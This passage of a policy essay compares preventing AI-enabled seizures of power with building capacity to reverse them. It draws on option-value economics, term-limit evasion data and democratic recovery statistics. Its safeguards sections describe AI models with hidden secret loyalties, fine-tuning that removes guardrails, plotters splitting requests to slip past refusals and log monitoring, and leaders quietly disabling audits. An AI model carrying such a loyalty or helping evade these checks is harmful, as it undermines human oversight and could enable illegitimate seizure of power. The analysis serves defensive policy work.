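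In this invented example, 20 points of the 35 per cent chance that somebody removes the regime fall in the first ten years, so reversal capacity that takes a generation to assemble would miss most of the opportunity. The effect also makes a usurper's early dependence on engineers or foreign suppliers less reassuring, because the usurper would know about that dependence and would work to end it.

MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, but is not confident that the events in the essay will happen. The process can also fail, because each extension requires the regime to solve new technical problems without mistakes or splits among its leaders, and its security may not improve fast enough.

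### The value of waiting

Even if a power grab might be permanent, a government still has to decide how much to give up to avoid the risk. In the 1970s, economists studying the destruction of natural areas developed a way to think about such decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that a planner could develop but never restore. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The main result of both papers is that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with averages lean too far towards the irreversible choice, because they ignore what they might learn by waiting.

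Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. In the first, the planner either develops the land or waits. At the start of the second, the planner finds out whether development or preservation is better. Someone who has already developed the land can do nothing with this information, but someone who waited can act on it. If *D* is the value of developing and *N* the value of not developing, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, the benefit of being able to learn before choosing is:

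E[max(*D*, *N*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*N*])

Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. It is never negative, because a person who knows the truth can always choose at least as well as one who has to go by averages. It also does not depend on a dislike of risk.

The same reasoning applies to an army that is considering a fleet of autonomous weapons. Deploying them would bring a benefit of 10, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they contain a secret loyalty that would let somebody seize power permanently, at a loss of 100. Deploying now is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5. Alternatively, the army could wait for an audit, which costs 3 and is certain to reveal any secret loyalty. In 95 per cent of cases it would then deploy the weapons and gain 10, and otherwise it would not deploy them. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5, so the army should wait.

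Suppose instead that people outside the group could remove the usurpers and repair the damage, with a loss of 20. Deploying now is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9. Waiting is still worth 6.5, so the army should deploy now.

| | Permanent loss of 100 | Repairable for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of deploying now | 5 | 9 |
| Value of waiting for the audit | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Option value (the most the audit is worth) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
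| Chance of a secret loyalty above which waiting wins | 3.3% | 30% |

Irreversibility makes the army nine times as sensitive to the danger, but if the chance of a secret loyalty were only 2 per cent, the army should still deploy at once. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defends the original theory against critics but insists that irreversibility is a reason to count an action's benefits as smaller, not a reason to rule it out.

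The result also depends on what share of secret loyalties the audit catches. If it caught only half, waiting would be worth 4.25, less than deploying now. The audit would have to catch at least two-thirds to be worth its cost of 3. The OECD's guidance on option value explains that uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual calculation only if there is also an opportunity to learn.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that arrives whatever is decided and information that only the action can produce. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether it holds oil. In the second case, the need for information strengthens the argument for doing at least a little.

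Auditors can examine a model's training data before it is deployed, but an army would mostly have to deploy armed robots to learn how they and their commanders behave in a real constitutional crisis. A small deployment, with too few weapons to support a coup, would teach the army little about a secret loyalty designed to stay hidden until the fleet was large. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest where auditors have good tools and weakest where the danger would appear only at full scale.

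The theory that supports caution before an irreversible step also supports giving something up to make the step reversible, if that is possible. People who favour prevention might not welcome this consequence. When repair became possible, the value of the army's best choice rose from 6.5 to 9, so the ability to repair the damage is worth up to 2.5, just as the audit is worth up to 4.5 when repair is impossible.

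### Precautions that are hard to undo

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) gives a version in which regulators should pay a premium to freeze the status quo and keep their flexibility while they gather information. In the example above, the premium is the 3 that the army pays for the audit.

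Sunstein also criticises vaguer appeals to precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he finds the weakest versions sensible, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. But he asks whether the precautionary principle in general offers any useful direction. One difficulty is that precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that policies may involve unrecoverable costs, and its example of irreversible investment is a fishing fleet, which has little use other than fishing.

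Centralisation is the clearest example in AI policy of how a government could lose most of its options through a measure meant to keep them open. A government worried about reckless competition or AI-designed bioweapons might put all advanced AI development under one authority. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could reduce both dangers, but it also describes a hypothetical scenario in which the US government, afraid of losing its lead to China, places AI development under a council of officials and company executives. One company provides the council's security systems and AI advisers. Within six years, its executives are steering national policy through the systems that both draft and assess policy proposals, and hardly anyone can get an independent view of what is happening.

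Surveillance raises a similar problem. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to give governments strong reasons to build widespread surveillance, partly to prevent catastrophes, and notes that it would also help them stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues add that many of the resources needed to make a society stable may be the same however long the stability lasts. Once a government has committed those resources in an emergency, it might need few more to extend that stability by several orders of magnitude.

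Regulators therefore cannot freeze the status quo, because all their options change who holds power. They can still compare how hard each measure would be to undo. A legislature can let a temporary audit requirement expire, but it may be unable to break up a merged national AI project that has become the army's only supplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends measures that are mostly relatively easy to undo, such as spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. The paper also warns that some measures, including agreements to share power, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion begins. Regulators who waited for better information until after that point would permanently lose those options.

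### Permanent by definition

Ambiguity in the word "irreversible" can also make a weak step in the argument hard to notice. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. People may mean that an action removes valuable future choices, or that it destroys something unique. A junta that kills a thousand people and falls after six months has done irreversible harm in the second sense, but its power grab was reversible. Those deaths belong in *T*, the temporary loss, and are not evidence about *r*.

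Stead and Hobbs use a stricter meaning, counting power concentration as extreme only if nobody can reverse it. This is a reasonable way to pick out the worst cases for study, but it makes extreme concentration irreversible by definition, so its irreversibility cannot show how a typical seizure would turn out. For example, *r* could be at most 0.1 if nine in ten seizures went on to meet the definition, but as high as 0.9 if only one in ten did. Stead and Hobbs do not estimate this proportion, and suggest studying historical cases and current trends to judge how likely different scenarios are.

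Their framework is more useful for locating the point of no return because it lists several mechanisms of entrenchment. Besides a ruler no longer depending on elites and workers, these include a self-reinforcing lead in AI, values fixed in AI systems, and a society becoming unable to do without AI. All of these may be absent when a usurper seizes power.

Irreversibility favours prevention over reversal only to the extent that a seizure of power leads quickly and reliably to entrenchment. Such entrenchment is most plausible when the army and the economy already run on AI that reliably obeys the usurper, and when the country has no serious foreign rival. It is much less plausible for a president who takes power with a few thousand drones in a country that still needs its dockers and tax inspectors. If armies automate ten years before the rest of the economy, a small group could seize a state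 during that decade but would struggle to run it alone, and the ability to reverse a seizure would be most useful in that period.

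## How preventive safeguards are evaded or removed

Spending on prevention achieves little if the usurper can evade the safeguards or switch them off, even when a power grab would be permanent. The most likely usurpers are heads of state, generals and company executives, who often have more authority over the safeguards than anyone else. People who prefer to invest in reversal capacity can therefore argue that preventive safeguards are too fragile to greatly lower *s*, the chance that an attempt ends in a seizure of power.

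### How the safeguards should work

Forethought recommends rules about how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and arrangements that give more people a say over AI.

A rule can be a law, a clause in a contract or a company policy. Laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal, while a company can quickly adopt or drop a policy. Forethought considers model specs and contracts between developers and governments especially practical. By April 2025 OpenAI had published a model spec and Anthropic a similar document that it calls a constitution. If such a document contains a principle against helping with illegitimate power grabs, outsiders can check whether the AI's behaviour matches it. But Forethought found that the rules at the time did not address coups, because AI was still too weak to give plotters much help.

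Forethought's broadest proposed rule is that AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. An army of law-following robots would not storm a parliament, whoever gave the order. This rule works only if the law is clear, and Forethought admits that nobody knows how an AI should interpret the law when different parties make contradictory claims about it. Constitutional crises usually involve such claims. Some dangerous acts, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may also be legal, so developers would have to forbid them separately.

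Forethought therefore also suggests that no one person in an army should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could divide the weapons into small groups under junior officers, so that a general has to go through human subordinates. Or it could require several people to approve orders to a large group, and let a court veto unlawful ones. More speculatively, Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human uprising.

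A developer can enforce its rules by training a model to refuse forbidden requests and by monitoring how people use it. A careful plotter would split the work into pieces that look innocent, such as lobbying, which is legal, or looking for a flaw in a computer system, which a person may do in order to repair it. Forethought recommends that developers also keep logs and review them later for patterns across many sessions. These reviews could expose a plotter who needs months of help, but they are much less useful for armed robots, where one bad response might be catastrophic. Forethought concludes that armies should not deploy AI systems until the systems are far more robust than those of 2025.

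An executive who has a version of the model without guardrails doesn't need to evade them. Developers could allow access to such versions only through a monitored interface, require several people's permission, or stop making them. Fine-tuning, which is extra training that researchers routinely carry out, makes it harder to control access to these versions because it can remove the guardrails from an ordinary model. Forethought says that defending against this needs more research.

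A model with a secret loyalty might pass every test of its behaviour, so auditors need to look inside it and at how the developer trained it. Forethought adds that they would ideally also see the record of every change to the training code. Early experiments with planted goals suggest that such access matters. Internal security should make a loyalty harder to insert. For example, one team would write the model spec, another would turn it into training data and a third would train the model. Several people would review all the code, and the company would store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model. All this assumes that human teams keep these jobs after AI could do them, and that the chief executive cannot overrule them.

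### Removal by the people constrained

80,000 Hours concedes that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. They would often have respectable reasons to give. Forethought acknowledges that many security measures slow researchers down, and that a court could demand a company's logs and use them as evidence against it. An executive who abolished code reviews before a coup could give the same explanation as one who only wanted to release a product sooner.

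How easily a person can remove a safeguard depends on who else has to agree:

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in a model spec | The developer's leaders | Staff, and outsiders if the spec is public |
| Separate teams for each stage of training | The chief executive | The board and the teams themselves |
| Terms of service in a government contract | The developer and the government together | Each needs the other's consent |
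| Law requiring audits | The legislature, or a president who controls it | Votes and publicity |
| Military AI from several developers | The defence ministry | Finding and installing replacements |

Safeguards can be weaker than they look. Using military AI from three companies, for example, provides little protection if all three build it with the same underlying model. Forethought warns that sharing a model could create a single point of failure.

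*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a nuclear security guide, cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This shows that somebody has to watch the people who provide security, though guards may not be especially dishonest, since they may make up much of the workforce and have the best opportunities to steal. The guide tells managers never to assume that staff are too loyal to become a threat, and to beware of trusting people because they are well liked. *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, adds that organisations should not assume that people follow security rules. A chief executive is harder to watch than a guard, because the people who ought to be watching usually work for the executive.

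### Presidents and term limits

Term limits are a preventive safeguard that many presidents want to remove and some have the power to. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined every case they could find in which a president's final permitted term expired between 2000 and August 2018. Their survey covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries. A few leaders appear more than once because they reached more than one limit.

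About a third of the incumbents who reached the end of their term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. Roughly two-thirds of those who tried succeeded. Together these shares imply that a little over a fifth of the incumbents who reached their limit managed to stay beyond it. (The survey lists 60 attempts, which is only about a quarter of 234, presumably because some incumbents left office before their term ran out.)

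None of the presidents who tried to stay in power past their term limits openly ignored the constitution. About two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, and 40 per cent of these failed. Other presidents introduced a new constitution and claimed that it reset the count of their terms, which worked every time. Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit failed only once. The least successful method was installing a successor whom the president hoped to control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev, which failed in two-thirds of cases.

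Popular resistance stopped the great majority of the failed attempts. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. The only court that Versteeg and colleagues found to have halted an attempt was Colombia's constitutional court, which prevented Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop an attempt and failed. In 30 per cent of the cases where incumbents stayed in office, a court helped them stay.

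Given these results, law-following AI is better protection against a general who breaks the law than against a president who can change it. If a president evades limits by changing the law or getting judges to reinterpret it, the AI has no legal grounds to refuse. It would obey the amended constitution, or the rulings of judges the president appointed. A developer could train it to uphold the constitution as it stood on a particular date, but then it would also obstruct legitimate amendments.

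The survey is less discouraging about safeguards in general. Most incumbents left on time, although many would presumably have done so without a limit. Some left because they expected that an attempt to stay would fail. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay, but he never tried because he knew it would not work. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably do not count this as an attempt, but as a result the share of attempts that failed understates how much good the limits did. They also acknowledge that deciding whether a president made a serious attempt is sometimes a matter of judgement.

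The comparison with AI also has limits. A president who stays for a third term may still lose the next election, so many of these evasions were not full seizures of power. The presidents in the survey also had no robot police, and if AI made protests easier to suppress, it would weaken the main obstacle that Versteeg and colleagues identified.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, suggest that a less demanding term limit may last longer. They argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a rule that makes them leave office only temporarily, because they can hope to return, and that other political forces can grow stronger while they are away. Forethought similarly warns that overly cautious AI rules would be burdensome and therefore easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. For example, a modest audit that a developer can finish in a week might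 outlast a thorough one that delays every release by three months.

### Voluntary promises

A safeguard can also fail without anyone removing it, if nobody can enforce it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement at the White House on the safety of advanced AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The agreement's official title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

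The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls were effective, and create a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. The steps are voluntary for now, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

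These promises resemble Forethought's recommendations for outside audits and strong boards, though they concern AI safety in general. Their obvious weakness as protection against a power grab is that the parties to the agreement are company leaders and a head of state. Forethought sees the biggest risks in these two groups and military officials. If a chief executive broke the agreement, the auditors' reports would go to a committee of their own company. If a president broke it, some of the people in a position to object would be overseers the president had chosen.

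In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the agreement a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs a centre for the study of the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking, or had previously promised, some of the steps in the agreement.

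The agreement could still be useful. If it leads companies to hire auditors and set up board committees, a legislature that later wanted compulsory audits could build on these arrangements. A company that dismissed its auditor would also have to explain why. But a law would address only the lack of enforcement against companies, and would do little about a president who controls the agency that enforces it.

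### Competition between armies

An army may also deploy AI before the safeguards are ready. Forethought and 80,000 Hours expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons but warn that competition could rush deployment. An army that spends a year testing its drones for secret loyalties gives a less careful rival a year's advantage. Its generals can see the rival's drones, while any secret loyalty in their own would be hidden and an audit might miss it.

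Forethought recommends that many independent groups test military AI in a wide range of scenarios before deployment, because rules such as "obey the law" and "never fire on citizens" may have dangerous exceptions that nobody has thought of. This testing is slow, and a government that believes it is about to lose a war will be tempted to skip it. The same emergency would make it easier for a dishonest leader to demand a simpler command structure in which military robots answer directly to the head of state.

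Trump's remarks on the day of the White House agreement show how a leader can use competition to argue against restrictions. He described AI as a race between the United States and China with no "second place", and promised that the government would not support calls for guardrails. He was talking about AI development in general, so his remarks do not prove that any army has dropped a safeguard. Competition makes it harder to be careful, but developers and armies can still choose to be. The day before Trump's remarks, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns, despite strong commercial competition.

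Rushed deployment matters more for prevention than the other failures do, because an army that relies on robots cannot easily withdraw them for an audit. If a country at war discovers that a tenth of its drones might be disloyal, it may keep flying them.

### When extra layers backfire

One response to unreliable safeguards is to add more of them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials sent extra guards to nuclear facilities, and many experts wanted still more. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. An additional guard might be working for the terrorists, guards may neglect their duties because they assume their colleagues will do the work, and an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

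All three could apply to AI. An extra auditor with access to a model is one more person who might tamper with it. Internal reviewers may be less careful because an external auditor will check the model later, while the external auditor relies on the internal review. A defence minister who has seen five favourable reports may agree to buy twice as many drones.

An extra layer of review does net harm only if it makes reviewers severely complacent. Suppose one reviewer finds a secret loyalty 60 per cent of the time. Two equally good reviewers whose failures were independent would find it 84 per cent of the time. If each relaxed because of the other, each one's detection rate would have to fall below about 37 per cent before the pair did worse than one conscientious reviewer.

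Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a simple security system with a growing number of guards. Only the danger that a new guard would bring the whole system down made extra guards counterproductive. Neglect of duty wasted effort and made this danger worse, while overconfidence did not cause the system to backfire. This simplified model covers guards, not AI audits, but it suggests developers should worry more about auditors who could do damage themselves than about complacent ones.

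In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, points out that a larger force can counter that danger with a rule that nobody performs a critical task alone. US practice requires two people for nuclear weapons, and the Russian guard forces require three. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, a force of ten has a 9.6 per cent chance of containing at least one disloyal guard, and a force of 50 has a 39 per cent chance. But the force of 50 has only a 9 per cent chance of containing at least two. With a two-person rule, the larger force is therefore about as safe from its own members as the smaller one is without the rule.

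For AI, this means that auditors should be able to read a model but not alter it, and at least two people should approve any change. Forethought recommends similar controls but acknowledges that two people could conspire. The calculation also assumes that guards become disloyal independently. A chief executive who appoints both people with access can defeat a two-person rule without persuading anyone.

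### What removal costs the usurper

Forethought offers several replies to the objection that leaders would remove the safeguards. Removing some safeguards requires the consent of more than one party. For example, a government cannot rewrite a developer's terms of service on its own, though it can pressure the developer, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Other powerful people benefit from transparency and shared decision-making, and may defend them. A leader also has less excuse to abolish a safeguard that has almost no drawbacks.

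Zambia provides an example of such a coalition. Versteeg and colleagues describe how President Frederick Chiluba harassed opponents to get an amendment extending presidential terms through parliament. The day before the bill was due, enough members looked ready to oppose it that Chiluba realised it might fail and withdrew his support.

Forethought also argues that many leaders would be opportunists. In its example, a leader starts to consider a coup only after getting advice from a model without guardrails that seizing power would best serve the leader's goals, along with a plan for doing so. Denying the leader access to such a model might prevent the attempt, even if a determined plotter could have evaded the restriction. In the expected-loss formula, this lowers *a*, the chance of an attempt, as well as *s*. Forethought suggests that safeguards might prevent most attempts this way. It has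 no data on how many future usurpers will be opportunists, but the experience of Rawlings and the earlier finding that coup plotters respond to their chances of success make the argument plausible.

Removing a safeguard takes time and can reveal the leader's plans. Versteeg and colleagues think constitutional amendments often fail because they are highly visible and give the opposition something to organise against. A president who repealed an audit law would provide a similar warning. Such a warning could also help people reverse a seizure. In the earlier timing example, people took two months to recognise a seizure and three to respond, which gave a 20 per cent chance of removing the group. If a public fight over the safeguards had already alerted them by the day of the seizure, they would save those two months, and the chance would rise to 28 per cent.

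Many safeguards can be removed without attracting attention. An executive might leave the logging system running but move the people who read the logs to another project. Auditors could guard against this by publishing a short statement every month, so that a missing statement would be a warning. This would only work if the company could not revoke their right to publish.

### Why fragility does not settle the choice

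An incumbent who can remove preventive safeguards can often also remove the means of reversing a power grab, such as an off-switch held in a ministry. Unless those means are harder to remove, the fragility of preventive safeguards is not a reason to favour reversal over prevention.

In the original example of the expected-loss formula, spending on prevention averted a loss of 0.81, while the same spending on reversal capacity averted 0.95. If usurpers remove the new preventive safeguards in 60 per cent of cases, the benefit of prevention falls to 0.32. If they remove the new reversal capacity equally often, its benefit falls to 0.38, and the ranking stays the same. But if they remove the reversal capacity in more than about 66 per cent of cases, prevention averts more loss.

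When the same people control both preventive safeguards and reversal capacity, reversal capacity is probably more exposed. A preventive safeguard has to survive until the seizure, but reversal capacity also has to survive for some time afterwards, when the usurpers command the army and no longer need to pretend to follow the rules.

The ability to reverse a power grab can be safer when it is held by people over whom the incumbent never had authority, such as a foreign ally. It may also attract less opposition in normal times, because an unused plan doesn't slow down a company's researchers every day. But preventive safeguards can have the same advantages. A foreign developer can refuse to supply AI that lacks protections against coups, and checking a model's digital fingerprint takes very little effort.

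The fragility argument is strong against safeguards that depend on the goodwill of the person they constrain, such as voluntary promises and company policies that a chief executive can change alone, and in countries where the president already controls the legislature and the courts. It is much weaker where several independent parties would have to agree to remove a safeguard, or where the public would notice its removal and could still act. In those places, it would often be better to move an existing audit out of the chief executive's control than to abandon audits and spend the money on reversal. CISAC advises organisations dealing with insider threats not to focus so heavily on prevention that they miss chances to limit the damage. This is sensible for governments too, provided the people they rely on to limit the damage do not answer to the usurper.

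## What it takes to reverse a seizure of power

The best-known argument for investing in recovery instead of prevention comes from *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about technological and environmental hazards by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing a particular harm, with resilience, which means recovering from whatever harm occurs and learning from it. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better because many serious dangers come as surprises. A defence designed for one threat may do nothing against another, while general resources help against most threats. *Risks in the Modern World*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives wealth as an example of such a resource.

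Suppose a government spends its whole budget on searching AI models for secret loyalties, and then a president openly orders the army to buy robots that obey only the president. The search wouldn't help, because the robots' loyalty isn't secret. Judges who could disable the robots would be useful whether the loyalty was secret or open.

Wildavsky favoured anticipation where people can reliably predict a danger and know how to stop it. He relied more on resilience as either kind of knowledge ran short. In 1988, a reviewer for the Cato Institute gave a slightly different rule, recommending anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic and suggesting that, for unfamiliar ones, people build a general capacity to respond. Both rules are reasons not to rely on anticipation alone for AI-enabled power grabs. Forethought can describe the danger in outline, but nobody knows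 who would attempt a grab or how, and the tools for finding a secret loyalty are immature.

However, Wildavsky's argument applies less well to coups than to accidents. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, notes that it depends partly on the strengths of trial and error, which requires the chance to try again. A country loses that chance once usurpers entrench themselves, whereas engineers can keep learning from burst boilers. Unlike an accident, a seizure of power also gives the usurpers control of the means of recovery, including the treasury, the communications network and the army, so much of the country's wealth helps them rather than their opponents.

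Resilience against a usurper therefore has to belong to people outside the usurper's group. This can be an advantage. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes Wildavsky's description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", and a usurper would like to capture a central authority.

### From recognition to restoration

People who want to undo a seizure of power must first recognise that it has happened. That requires information its perpetrators don't control, such as leaks from officials or reports from foreign journalists.

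They then have to agree that the seizure is illegitimate, which is harder when a leader has acted through legislation and court rulings. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, studied countries where elected governments gradually eroded democracy and found that its defenders often disagree about what is happening, how urgent it is and how to respond. People could settle part of this argument in advance. For example, opposition parties and regional governors could publicly agree that a president who ignores a supreme court ruling has lost the right to command the army. If they waited until after the seizure to decide, each would have a reason to see what the others said first.

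Officers and officials will join a reversal, like a coup, only if they think enough others will. The regime's opponents need a person or body with the authority to call on them, and a communication channel that the regime can neither block nor fake. Opposition parties also have to cooperate. V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, reports that broad coalitions have helped many countries restore democracy, while a divided opposition helps the autocrat.

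Next, the opponents need leverage, either through force or by withholding something that the group that seized power needs. Workers can strike, tax collectors can stop collecting, foreign governments can impose sanctions, and soldiers can refuse to fire.

Finally, somebody has to restore the institutions. This requires a lawful successor, enough trustworthy people to fill important posts, and some way to make the victors, such as a colonel who overthrew a dictator, give up the powers they took from the usurper.

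One weak step can ruin the whole attempt. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is 33 per cent. If the chance of applying enough leverage is only 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to 4 per cent. Perfecting one of the other steps would then raise it only to 5 per cent, whereas raising the chance of effective leverage to 20 per cent would raise it to 8 per cent. A government that wants to invest in reversal capacity should therefore look for the weakest step.

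### How often democracies recover

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project at the University of Gothenburg uses ratings by more than 4,000 experts to measure how democratic countries are. Researchers use its electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, to identify episodes of autocratization, in which a country's score falls by at least 0.1, usually over several years.

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) covers the 96 episodes of democratic decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019. It distinguishes resilience to onset, meaning that no decline begins, from resilience to breakdown, meaning that a decline stops before the country becomes an autocracy. The V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg also covers recoveries after a breakdown. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines whether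 these recoveries last.

| Outcome | Period | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decline begins in a given year | 1900–2019 | 98% of years at risk | Boese and colleagues |
| A decline stops before breakdown | 1900–2019 | 19 of 84 completed episodes (23%) | Boese and colleagues |
| Democracy returns soon after a breakdown | 1994–2023 | 54% of breakdowns | V-Dem |
| The recovery holds for five years | Since 1994 | Just over 10% of recoveries | Bianchi and colleagues |

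Even at the rate of 98 per cent, a democracy has about a 36 per cent chance of starting to decline within 20 years, and at the rate since 1993 the chance is about 42 per cent. The 98 per cent figure also does not measure how well preventive safeguards work, since nobody may have tried to take power in many of those years.

Recovery after a democratic breakdown resembles reversal, while stopping a decline before breakdown is late prevention. The chance of recovery after breakdown has been about one in two, much higher than the 0.2 used for *r* in the original example of the expected-loss formula. But breakdown is a broader category than seizure. It includes countries where elections have become unfair but the opposition can still campaign and sometimes win, as it did in Zambia in 2021. A group that already controls the army and the executive would usually be harder to remove.

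These figures also mostly describe fast recoveries. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), who explain the method behind them in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, count a recovery as a reversal only if it begins within five years of the end of the decline, a limit they call arbitrary but reasonable. This includes Argentina's return to democracy in 1973 but excludes its return in 1983, when the gap was six years. V-Dem finds that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than a decade. Old dictatorships do fall, but researchers often classify what follows as a new process of democratization.

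Bianchi and colleagues object that many of V-Dem's reversals are poor evidence of democratic resilience. In 36 of the 68 cases where a country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy, it was not a democracy at either the start or the end. This criticism doesn't affect the 54 per cent figure, which covers only countries that started as democracies. Their more serious finding is that recoveries to democracy have become less durable. About 82 per cent of those before 1994 lasted at least five years, compared with just over 10 per cent since then. The only two recent successes they identify, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

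Bianchi and colleagues use a strict test. They count a recovery as failed if the country's score drops by more than 0.05 within five years. That is half the fall V-Dem requires for an episode of autocratization, so some of the failures may be fairly mild. Even so, the contrast with earlier decades is large, and the researchers applied the same test to both periods.

Combining the two rates suggests that only about 6 per cent of breakdowns since 1994 have led to a quick recovery that then held for five years. But using 0.06 as an estimate of *r* would be wrong, because a country that recovers and then declines again has not suffered permanent rule. Each relapse still gives someone another chance to entrench themselves. If they succeeded in one relapse out of five, the chance of permanent rule over five relapses would be 67 per cent.

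Boese and colleagues also found that democracies with strong courts were less likely to begin declining and more likely to avoid breakdown if they did. The same was true of democracies with long democratic experience. Richer democracies were less likely to begin declining, but wealth made no detectable difference after that, which fits poorly with the idea that wealth is a general source of resilience. Strong legislatures also made no clear difference once a decline had started. Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims, and these are correlations from fewer than a hundred episodes. Still, the correlations suggest that strengthening independent courts is worthwhile for people who are unsure whether to prioritise prevention or recovery.

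### Poland and Hungary

Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries tend not to last. Autocrats leave behind loyal officials and repressive laws, the politicians who replace them often want to keep the powers they inherit, and the international environment has become less supportive of democracy. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 after promising to limit presidential power. In 2018 he dismissed the prime minister and gave the job to the former president he had defeated in 2015.

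Poland shows how much officials loyal to a defeated party can obstruct the next government. The Law and Justice party (PiS) came to power in 2015, took control of public broadcasting and packed the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews laws. It lost power in 2023, before democracy had broken down by V-Dem's measure, so its opponents had an easier task than people facing a completed seizure. Donald Tusk's new government tried to make the media less political, but the Tribunal obstructed it. Parliament then passed two government bills to reform the Tribunal, and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, used his veto and the Tribunal itself to resist them. In June 2025 voters elected Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS also supported, to succeed Duda.

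Hungary's new government has moved much faster, even though Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed for 16 years. On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats, according to *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026). Fidesz won 38 per cent of the vote and 26 per cent of the seats. In 2022 the same electoral system gave Fidesz 68 per cent of the seats for 54 per cent of the vote. The system favours the winner, which helped Orbán keep the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution and then gave Tisza that majority in 2026.

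In June parliament retroactively limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which prevents Orbán from returning to the post. A much larger constitutional amendment on 13 July dismissed the president, Tamás Sulyok, and forced Constitutional Court judges over 70 to leave, including the court's president (Gizińska, 2026, *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*). According to Ara's *Is the express democratization in Hungary stalling?*, Sulyok denounced an "abuse of political power" and threatened to go to court, but ratified the amendment five days later. Parliament was due to choose András Baka, whom Orbán's government had once removed from office for being too critical, as the next president on 11 August.

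Some of Orbán's system was harder to remove. Fidesz appointees still controlled the prosecutor general's office in July, so the amendment created the basis for a separate prosecutor to investigate the theft of public funds, according to GlobalSource Partners' *A second round in the power fight between Tisza and Fidesz*. The *Journal of Democracy* essay *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) adds that the new government has inherited compromised institutions, reshaped courts and media, and very little money.

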